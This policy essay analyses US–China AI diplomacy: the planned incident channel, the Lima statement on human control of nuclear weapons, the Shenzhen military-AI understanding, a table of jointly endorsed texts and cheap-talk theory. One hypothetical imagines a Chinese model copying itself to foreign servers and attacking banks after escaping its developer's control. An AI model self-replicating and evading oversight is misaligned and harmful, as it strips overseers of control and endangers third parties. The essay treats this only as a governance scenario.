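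Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com.

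The part about testing is more ambitious than anything in the September texts. At Bletchley, China did not join the agreement on testing models, and in Seoul it did not endorse the ministers' passage on external evaluations. Comparing methods is much easier than letting a rival examine a model, since a government can explain how it tests for help with biological weapons without revealing what it found. Still, the two governments would be discussing with each other for the first time how to check a frontier model before release. Bessent was describing what he expected, and the Chinese announcement does not promise such a discussion.

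His phrase about human judgment is also close to Xi's phrase about human control. He spoke in similar terms about human involvement in military decisions after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

### What nobody has defined

The two governments left "incident" undefined in September and still had not defined it publicly by mid-November. At that point, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

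The American proposal before the summit would have covered only incidents that threaten national security. The final wording has no such limit, although Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents, which narrows the scope a little.

According to EconoTimes, he also said that each side should be able to give prompt warning of serious incidents involving its own models. Suppose a Chinese developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself to servers abroad and is attacking banks. With a quick warning, American banks could better defend themselves, and American officials would learn that Beijing had not ordered the attack. But the warning would also reveal that the model could do this and that its developer had lost control of it. If the attack looked likely to stop by itself, Chinese officials might well say nothing. Without an agreed threshold for what counts as a serious incident,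 they could still claim to have kept their word.

A company would probably know about such an event before its government did, but neither announcement mentions companies. The channel would work only if developers reported quickly to their own governments.

Some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to Berkowitz. A closer precedent may be the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union, which committed each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI announcements do not specify what kind of event would require a message.

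Staffing matters because a line is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments had military lines at the time but lacked the will to use them. An AI alert could arrive during a similar crisis, and the side receiving it would have to judge whether it was an honest warning or a cover story.

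### Did the November exchange take place?

Neither government appears to have announced, by 5 December 2026, that the exchange due in November had happened, and there is no published result.

The channel still seemed unfinished on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two countries "are establishing" it. In the same speech he said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to a "new Shenzhen dialogue". These statements gave observers reason to expect news from Shenzhen.

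Xinhua reported Xi's call to guard against AI's risks and said the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship, but its account does not mention the dialogue or the channel. According to Xinhua, Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", which is not obviously a remark about danger. The day after the meeting, Bessent described the understanding on military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of his remarks, does not mention the dialogue either.

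Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese business publication Caixin about what the two countries should discuss next. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he still described the exchange as scheduled for November and did not say it had taken place.

The promised exchange on AI was more likely delayed, or too minor to announce, than deliberately kept private. Both sides had announced the date in advance, and Bessent had good reason to publicize a success. Officials may still have met quietly. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts were in the same city and could have counted a conversation about AI there as the exchange, and governments sometimes keep technical talks private so that experts can speak freely. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may clarify what happened.

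### A practical advance or a thin one?

The case for the new arrangement is that, unlike a declaration, it requires officials to keep working after their governments have endorsed it. A dialogue needs people, dates and an agenda, and a channel needs staff on both sides. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). He was speaking of the summit as a whole, which also included a promised memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. Other analysts told CBS News that there had been no major breakthrough but that the working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

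The two governments also don't need to agree about AI for contact to be useful. An American official has a reason to want a phone call if a Chinese model attacks an American hospital, whether that official thinks loss of control is science fiction or the greatest danger of the century. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for contact in *Before the first AI crisis*, whose full title adds that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". They wrote on 25 September, shortly before the White House published its fact sheet, and noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

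Sceptics can point out that the announcements gave only two sentences to the dialogue and one to the channel, and that the important terms have no public definition. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but objects that incident reporting begins only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and that an idea that has become official US policy stands in the way. Bessent's remarks on testing before release point in the direction Abiri wants, although an exchange of good practice would not bind any developer.

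The arrangement improves on the declarations in one respect, because people can see whether the governments carry it out. They can check whether a meeting takes place, and officials on each side will know whether the other answered. In October, participants in a Brookings Institution discussion were already working on the practical side, as China Daily reported in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

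The evidence so far supports the sceptics. The Geneva talks led to no second round, and the first deadline of the new dialogue seems to have passed without either government reporting a meeting. A delay of a few weeks would not matter much. But if the two governments reach the spring of 2027 without naming a contact or agreeing on what counts as an incident, it will be hard to argue that they were ever very worried about an incident happening.

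## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its readout, the White House wrote that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most specific position on AI that the American and Chinese governments have both published.

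Each government put the sentence in its own readout of the Lima meeting. They signed nothing and issued no joint statement. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would state it "as an agreement", but the readout used the verb "affirmed". The word "maintain" implies that humans in both countries already controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither government was promising to change anything.

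The sentence on human control does not mention AI. The connection comes from the rest of the paragraph, which is about AI safety. Read on its own, the sentence would also rule out a simple automatic trigger without AI.

### The Chinese text

Beijing published the same commitment. Han and Yang, reporting for Xinhua, give it as "应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定", roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons", and attribute it to both presidents. The Chinese wording can also mean upholding a decision that humans control nuclear use, but the foreign ministry's English version removes the ambiguity. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints that version beside the American one. The two sentences differ only in that the presidents "stressed" the need in the Chinese government's version and affirmed it in the American one. Officials had almost certainly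 agreed on the wording beforehand.

The sentences around it differ more.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | The leaders affirmed the need to address them and improve AI safety | Nothing in the joint passage |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control |
| Military AI in general | The leaders stressed the need to develop it prudently and responsibly | Nothing |

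It is odd that the Chinese account omits the line on military AI, because China called for much the same prudence in its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Beijing may have wanted a shorter text, or it may not have wanted to record a joint position with Washington on how its armed forces develop technology. Both accounts record the two presidents' agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but only the American one records an agreement on military AI in general.

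### How the two governments got there

American officials had wanted a statement like this for at least a year. Before the Woodside meeting in November 2023, press reports suggested that Biden and Xi might promise to limit AI in *nuclear command and control*, the people, procedures and systems a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. They announced only the talks later held in Geneva. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match American, British and French promises that humans would always make the decision. That September, China declined to endorse the outcome document of the military-AI summit in Seoul, which included a passage on nuclear weapons.

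In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether and how China's position had changed since Seoul. Sullivan answered that he could not speak for Beijing, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). When asked again, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before.

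The Chinese government has not explained why it waited. One likely reason is that it was resisting nuclear talks of any kind. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions months of reported Chinese reluctance to hold such talks, and in July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Joining an American initiative on nuclear risk a few weeks later would have been awkward.

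China also has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. A smaller force depends more on secrecy to survive an attack, so Chinese officers may have worried that a promise about how they control their weapons would lead to questions about the systems themselves. Beijing's preferred test of a responsible nuclear power is a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In July 2024 it proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. From that point of view, the United States was asking China for a small promise while refusing to make a much larger one.

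Xi's reasons for agreeing in November are less clear. Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that the next administration would act on what the leaders had discussed. Xi gave up very little by agreeing to the sentence. He may have wanted to end his dealings with Biden on a cooperative note, or to show Trump's team that cooperation was possible. The wording was also narrower than anything the Americans had previously asked China to endorse.

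### "I don't believe there is an imminent risk"

When a reporter asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was, he said, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk" of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. His long-term concern was that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to reach a common view on almost anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he said, and human control was a simple principle to start with.

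He described the sentence as a step in *nuclear risk reduction*, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. Arms control, by contrast, deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He avoided predicting further steps.

Sullivan's answer makes the Lima sentence weak evidence that either government feared an AI launching missiles. The United States also gave nothing up by agreeing to it. GZERO Media reported that Biden had issued a national security memorandum the month before that already dealt with the matter. Its accompanying rules barred American agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions.

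The promise is arguably still worth making, because a system is easier to rule out before anyone has built it and before generals and contractors want to keep it. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack could one day be tempted to let a machine retaliate for them. If China or the United States considered this, officials who opposed it could cite their own president's statement in Lima.

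### From the sensor to the missile

A nuclear launch in response to an apparent attack would involve several stages, and the Biden–Xi statement clearly applies to only one of them.

The process begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars that track whatever rises over the horizon. AI could help to tell a missile from a forest fire, a space launch or sunlight on clouds, and the Lima sentence does not restrict this use.

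Analysts then interpret the signals. They combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence, such as the movements of enemy submarines, to estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. A government could give this entire job to an AI system, with no human analyst checking the result, and still comply with the statement.

Next, military officers brief the leader on how much time is left, which targets are available and what might happen if the leader waits. An AI system could write this briefing or recommend an option. It could also leave options out, which might influence the leader more than a recommendation would. The sentence does not cover such advice either, as long as a person makes the choice.

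Under the statement, a machine may not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments did not specify which human must be in control, how much time that person needs or what they must know. A leader could authorise a submarine captain in advance to fire under certain conditions, and a human would still be deciding. "Use" probably doesn't cover lesser orders, such as putting bombers on alert or moving missile launchers out of their bases. An automated system that gave those orders could convince a rival that an attack was coming, without either government breaking its word.

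After the decision to use nuclear weapons, the order has to reach the crews, with codes to prove that it is genuine. AI could route messages around damaged parts of a network, but a fault could also send an order that nobody gave. Such a launch would not be under human control, but the Lima sentence contains no rule about the software that might cause it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch. If so, Perimeter would have satisfied the Lima sentence, although many people find the system alarming.

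The last stage is delivery. Missiles have steered themselves to fixed targets for decades, and nobody thinks this takes the decision away from humans. A weapon that used AI to choose a new target in flight would be a harder case, because choosing a target is arguably part of deciding to use the weapon. The two governments have not said how they would treat such a weapon.

Neither government can check what the other does at any of these stages. From outside, a command centre where an officer weighs the evidence looks the same as one where an officer approves whatever appears on the screen. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine some of each country's most secret systems.

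### A false alarm with a human in charge

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are in a crisis. Officials in one of them put the chance of a surprise attack at one in 10,000 on any given night. Their new AI warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 nights without an attack.

On these figures, a million such nights would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is 99 out of roughly 1,099, or about 9%.

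One night, sunlight reflects off high clouds and the system classifies it as five missiles. The screen shows an attack with "99% confidence", because the designers chose to display the detection rate. A second AI system writes the president's briefing from the first system's output, so the two appear to the president to be independent sources that agree. A general says the missiles will land in 20 minutes and recommends firing before then. The president asks two questions, thinks for six minutes and orders the launch.

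A human made that decision, so the government could truthfully claim to have done what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Arguably, the president was not really in control, because control requires a fair understanding of the situation. That reading is sensible, but neither government has publicly adopted it, and defining how much understanding is enough would be difficult.

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms without AI. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced similar warnings. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because five missiles seemed far too few for a real first strike.

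Better software might have recognised the sunlight in 1983, so AI could make false alarms rarer. But that is hard to confirm, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Developers have to train and test such systems on simulations, which may not include the odd conditions that cause mistakes. People also tend to trust a machine that is nearly always right, so an officer in Petrov's position might find it harder to overrule a system that had not made an error in ten years.

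The danger in this example arises only if a country is willing to fire before the incoming missiles land. For decades China planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which gives leaders time to discover that there was no attack. But according to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, China is building early-warning satellites and radars and developing the ability to launch on warning. If that is right, the stages that the Lima sentence leaves out are becoming more important for China.

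### The broader Western pledge and the military-AI summits

The United States, Britain and France had already made a wider promise in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers sensors, analysis and advice, and "executing" transmission and delivery. Under that promise, a human would at least have had to take part in judging the false alarm described above before the warning reached the president. The promise still has gaps, because each government decides for itself which actions are "critical" and a person can be involved without paying much attention.

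American diplomats struggled to get others to accept this formula. The United States included it in the first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but removed it from the final version that November, presumably to attract more support.

The same wording came up at a separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action that did not address nuclear weapons. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint" that repeated the wording on informing and executing nuclear decisions. The nuclear passage may not have been China's only objection, since the blueprint covers many other subjects.

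The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the about 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. China, which has not endorsed a text from these summits since The Hague, stayed out again, and this time the United States did too. The United States therefore supported these texts for no longer than it had supported the civilian summit statements on safety.

### The General Assembly votes

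On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Unlike the two AI resolutions of 2024, it went to a recorded vote, with 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record.

The Assembly demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until those weapons no longer exist. According to the United Nations, nine countries voted against: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

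China is not on that list. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

All three governments voted against a resolution demanding human control of nuclear weapons, although they had promised the most on it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI. American diplomats had objected to another resolution, on military AI more broadly, because they thought it could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

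That explanation fits Britain and France less well. The text itself gave all the nuclear powers reasons to object. It begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee they are never used, which governments that rely on nuclear deterrence are usually reluctant to endorse. It also covers whole systems, whereas the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could intend to keep a human in charge of every launch and still not want the Assembly to have a say in how it builds its radar software.

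The table below sets out the texts that deal directly with human control of nuclear weapons.

| Text | What humans should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper with Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Co-author | Not involved |
| Seoul military-AI blueprint, September 2024 | The same | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision | Published | Published |
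| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Voted against | Abstained |

The only wording both governments have accepted is also the narrowest. This supports the idea that the breadth of the Seoul text was part of China's difficulty with it. It also suggests that a second bilateral sentence, for example on early warning, would be much harder to negotiate than the one agreed in Lima.

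The resolution may still have some use. RSIS thinks it has established a platform for continuing discussion of the human role in these systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more cautious and describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. It will be hard for the resolution to achieve much if no country that owns such systems supports it.

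### The Shenzhen understanding, November 2026

Trump and Xi may have gone further than Biden and Xi did, but the public evidence for this comes almost entirely from one American official. They met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC, in remarks carried by AsiaOne, that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

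This would cover far more than nuclear weapons. It could apply to an airstrike, a naval blockade or a large cyberattack, and possibly to AI systems that choose targets for human commanders. But it is weaker in one respect, because Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", whereas Biden and Xi affirmed human "control". An officer who presses a button to approve an AI-generated list of 500 targets is involved, but it is debatable whether that officer controls the attack.

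Bessent's descriptions do not quite agree. If humans must take part in "any" military decision that an AI system makes, warships could not leave their defensive guns in automatic mode, as navies have done for decades when missiles approach too fast for a person to react. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That rule would let navies keep using these guns as they do now, but it would also let AI run most of an operation once a human had started it.

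Much would then depend on what "major" means, and the two sides might disagree. If a swarm of drones sank one patrol boat, the side that lost the boat might consider that major even if the side that sent the drones did not. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards, but Reuters' report of the interview does not specify any.

China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. In Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control ("确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下" in Xinhua's Chinese-language readout). This could include military AI, but the readout mentions neither weapons nor military decisions, and it attributes the remark to Xi alone. Xinhua's English version does not mention a military understanding either.

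In Lima, by contrast, both governments published nearly the same sentence within hours and attributed it to both presidents. If officials had settled the wording of a Shenzhen understanding in advance, Beijing could easily have confirmed it. Xi may still have agreed with something Trump said in the room. Xi's general support for human control makes this plausible, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish a loosely worded exchange about their armed forces.

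Trump's account, at least as reported that day, was vaguer than Bessent's. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, but he did not describe them.

The two presidents also had an obvious opportunity to put something in writing when they met Vladimir Putin the same day. His government had never matched the Lima sentence, and the three leaders issued a declaration that deals partly with nuclear weapons. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Reuters' summary of the declaration does not mention AI. The three could easily have repeated the Lima sentence, adding Russia to it. Perhaps Putin objected, or nobody proposed it.

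Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks, was for American companies to keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had again tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. His comments and the new restrictions are compatible with a rule that humans should authorise major attacks, but they make it less likely that either side would accept the other's word on how its armed forces use AI.

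No terms had appeared by 5 December 2026. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Neither has said whether it extends the Lima sentence, replaces it or is unrelated to it. Bessent's claim would be much easier to believe if the two governments issued a short joint text at the G20 summit in Miami that defined which actions count as "major" and what the human has to do.

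## What the United States and China have both endorsed, compared text by text

The United States and China have both endorsed six of the eight main texts on AI risk from 2023 to 2026. Together they have acknowledged deliberate misuse of AI three times, but catastrophic harm and problems of control only once, at Bletchley. They have never both endorsed a threshold for dangerous models. The only position on military AI that both have endorsed in these texts is the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

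### The coding rules

These counts depend on what qualifies as mentioning a danger. A mention anywhere in a declaration or resolution counts, including in the footnotes. The Lima and Washington meetings produced a separate readout from each government instead of a single text, so a mention there counts only if both governments published it as a joint position.

This comparison excludes speeches, even when they go further than the text. According to a UN press release, the American representative who introduced the first UN resolution noted the "many existential challenges" posed by AI, but the resolution mentions none. The comparison also excludes Xi's remark in Washington that AI must develop under human control. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts his remark with Trump's repeated dismissals of the danger, so the remark was hardly a joint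 position.

The rules for each column are:

- *Catastrophic harm*: yes if the text uses "catastrophic" or an equivalent word for what AI might do, or describes how AI could help to kill people on a very large scale.
- *Loss of control*: yes if the text treats AI that acts against human intent or escapes human oversight as a danger. A general call for human oversight is not enough.
- *Misuse*: yes if the text mentions deliberate harmful use of AI by people.
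- *Thresholds*: yes if the text sets, or promises to work out, a level of capability or risk at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards.
- *Military use*: yes if the text takes a position on how armed forces use AI, "excluded" if it mentions the subject only to leave it out, and no if it is silent.
- *Endorsement*: yes if the government is on the list of countries or sponsors, or published the joint position itself. Letting a UN resolution pass without a vote is not enough.

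A question mark in the table means that a careful reader could reasonably give the opposite answer.

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Misuse | Thresholds | Military use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | No | No | Yes | No? | Excluded | Yes | Yes |
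| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | Excluded | Yes | Yes |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | No? | No? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | No? | No | Excluded | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Washington announcements, September 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

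### Doubtful entries

Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wrote of "severe" risks, not "catastrophic" ones. The entry is a yes because they gave chemical and biological weapons as an example, and such weapons could kill a great many people, although the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20. Requiring the word "catastrophic" would change the entry to no and leave Bletchley as the only text in the table that mentions catastrophe.

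The Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" has a question mark because it is broad enough to include minor failures. It still gets a yes because the governments tied it to human intent and later returned to the subject. In the text published by the UK government, they ask developers to be open about their plans, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control".

It is unclear whether the Lima statement counts as a warning about AI risk, for two reasons. First, a promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands is different from a warning about loss of control, because a machine that fires a missile on its government's orders is doing what its owners intended. Second, neither government wrote that AI might cause anyone to use nuclear weapons, although the harm those weapons do is well known.

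The threshold entry for the American resolution matters most, because a yes would mean that the two countries had jointly endorsed a threshold. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) calls on member states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights. "Undue" implies a limit, and stopping use is a clearer consequence than anything the ministers agreed in Seoul. The entry is still a no, because the resolution neither defines that limit nor commits states to defining it.

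The Paris signatories wrote about risks to "information integrity". A chatbot that invents facts does damage similar to deliberate disinformation, the more familiar example, even when no one misuses the chatbot.

Coding the texts by hand is slow, but automated summaries are a poor substitute. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, sorts documents by the risks and governance strategies they address. Its entry for the American resolution, AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), lists the thematic tags as still in progress. The entry's machine-generated summary, which is marked as unreviewed by an editor, covers digital divides, human rights and data governance but omits accidents and malicious actors. Anyone coding from it would wrongly enter "no" for misuse.

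### Differences that the table hides

Both UN resolutions address misuse, and ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that both warned of AI's dangers, but the American warning is much stronger. The two resolutions share a clause about the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems. In the American version, such practices "pose risks", and a long list of harms follows. In the Chinese version, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), they "could pose potential risks and challenges", and no list follows.

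The Chinese drafters appear to have started from the American sentence and weakened it. China had co-sponsored the longer version in March, so the drafters did not necessarily reject the list. They may have thought it out of place in a resolution about helping poorer countries.

Each country joined as a sponsor of the other's resolution after the draft had been submitted. The UN General Assembly's record of the American draft, dated 11 March 2024, lists 55 initial sponsors. China was not among them but had joined by the time the resolution was adopted ten days later. The Chinese draft of 25 June had 28 initial sponsors, not including the United States, which had joined by 1 July.

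The American resolution encourages governments to support testing for risks "prior to the deployment and use" of AI systems. It also encourages ways for users and third parties to report misuses and "artificial intelligence incidents", more than two years before the two countries agreed on a channel for such incidents. By co-sponsoring the resolution, China accepted both ideas in principle. Two months later, China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement, which discussed external evaluations of frontier models that could pose severe risks. The resolution, by contrast, covers civilian AI in general and leaves open who should do the testing.

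The United States and China endorsed the same wording on access to technology, but they already disagreed about whether the United States was living up to it. On the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, according to ABC News, Ambassador Fu Cong thanked the United States for its positive role and then criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said American actions did not foster the inclusive business environment that the resolution calls for.

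A "no" in the military column can reflect a deliberate omission. The Seoul ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which in practice leaves out models that a government builds only for its own armed forces. The Associated Press reported that in Washington the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. That agreement was separate from the AI channel, but neither government excluded military systems from the channel, so an "AI incident" could in principle involve one.

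### Does specific wording cost a signature?

The texts in the table that both the United States and China endorsed were general (Bletchley), narrow (Lima), mostly about development and access (the UN resolutions) or procedural (Washington). The Seoul ministerial statement described dangerous capabilities in detail, and China was not listed among its endorsers.

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration from the AI Impact Summit, which is general, mostly about access, and does not describe any danger. The Paris statement was also general and largely about access, but the United States refused to endorse it, apparently because of subjects other than safety. Vague language about risk is therefore not enough to get both countries to sign.

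The Lima sentence also fits the pattern poorly. It identifies a particular decision and who should control it, which makes it one of the most specific positions in the table. Calling it "narrow" makes it fit, but explaining the six joint endorsements then takes four different reasons, and with that many reasons almost any text could be made to fit.

A more modest version of the claim holds up better: detailed language about what a dangerous model might do has led one country to withhold its signature, but leaving such language out has not guaranteed both signatures. Paris fits this version, as does Lima, which says nothing about what a model might do. But only one text in the table, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, contains such language. If wording made no difference and the two texts without joint endorsement were a random pair from the eight, Seoul would be one of them a quarter of the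 time.

Adding three texts on military AI brings the total to 11. Both countries endorsed the general call to action from The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in September 2024, and neither country supported the 2025 General Assembly resolution on nuclear command and control. Four of the 11 texts lacked the support of one or both countries.

The blueprint and the 2025 resolution count as specific largely because of their wording on human control of nuclear weapons, so Lima must too. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the fourth specific text. Three of the four lacked support from the United States, China or both. If specific wording made no difference to support, an overlap at least this large between specific texts and texts lacking support would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

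Even this figure overstates the strength of the pattern. The calculation treats the 11 texts as independent, but the same two governments were involved each time, and China's decisions in May and September 2024 may have had a single cause. The sample is not random, and anyone who now sorts the texts into "specific" and "general" already knows who endorsed them. China's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement may also have had more to do with the format of the meeting than with the wording.

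The change of government in Washington is a competing explanation. Every yes in the table's five subject columns comes from a text of 2023 or 2024, when Biden was president, and the three later texts have none. The missing country also changed, from China in Seoul to the United States in Paris. So the specific language may have disappeared because of who was in office and what the summit hosts wanted to discuss, and the rivalry between the two countries may have had little to do with it.

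The pattern could also be stronger than the table can show, because the table includes only texts that survived negotiation. If negotiators removed a sentence about deception or self-copying because one delegation would have walked out, the published text looks general and both countries appear as endorsers. If officials abandoned a whole draft for that reason, it isn't in the table at all. This makes it hard to judge how often specific wording leads a delegation to object.

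The incident channel could be a better test than another summit of whether the United States and China can agree about AI risk only when the wording is vague. For the channel to work, American and Chinese officials would need to agree on which events require a warning, and China would take part in the drafting from the start, as it apparently did not in Seoul. If both governments published a definition that included a model escaping its developer's control, that would be strong evidence that they can agree on specific wording.

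## How much a signature reveals about what a government believes

A government could endorse a precise description of a runaway AI model without believing that anyone will ever build one. Outsiders can learn something about its beliefs from its signature (here, any kind of endorsement) only if it might not have signed had it thought the danger imaginary. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in the cases of job applicants and countries close to war, and much of their work applies to AI summits.

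### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that has little direct consequence for the speaker, whether or not it is sincere. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard mathematical model of it in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests partly conflict, so the sender is tempted to mislead, and the receiver knows this. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The message can convey more when the two sides' interests are more alike.

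Suppose a government privately rates the danger of losing control of AI on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rival considers every rating equally likely. The government would like the rival to believe the rating is 0.1 higher than it is, because a frightened rival develops AI more cautiously. It can't credibly announce an exact figure, because if the rival subtracted 0.1 from every announced figure, the government would add another 0.1.

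The government can, however, credibly send one of two vague messages, "the danger is small" for ratings below 0.3 or "the danger is serious" for ratings above. The rival takes the first to mean 0.15 on average and the second to mean 0.65. A government with a true rating of 0.2 would like the rival to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, it truthfully says the danger is small. In the simplest version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, this pair can sustain at most two messages. If the government wanted to exaggerate by only 0.02, they could sustain five. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the rival would learn nothing from its message.

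In this example, "serious" covers every value from 0.3 to 1. The Bletchley Declaration is vague partly because governments drafted it by consensus, but even a government writing alone might not be believed if it said anything more precise.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of Sally, a job applicant, to explain when words can be trusted. If only an able person would enjoy a demanding job, Sally has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. If she would want the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays more, the company learns nothing from her claim to be able.

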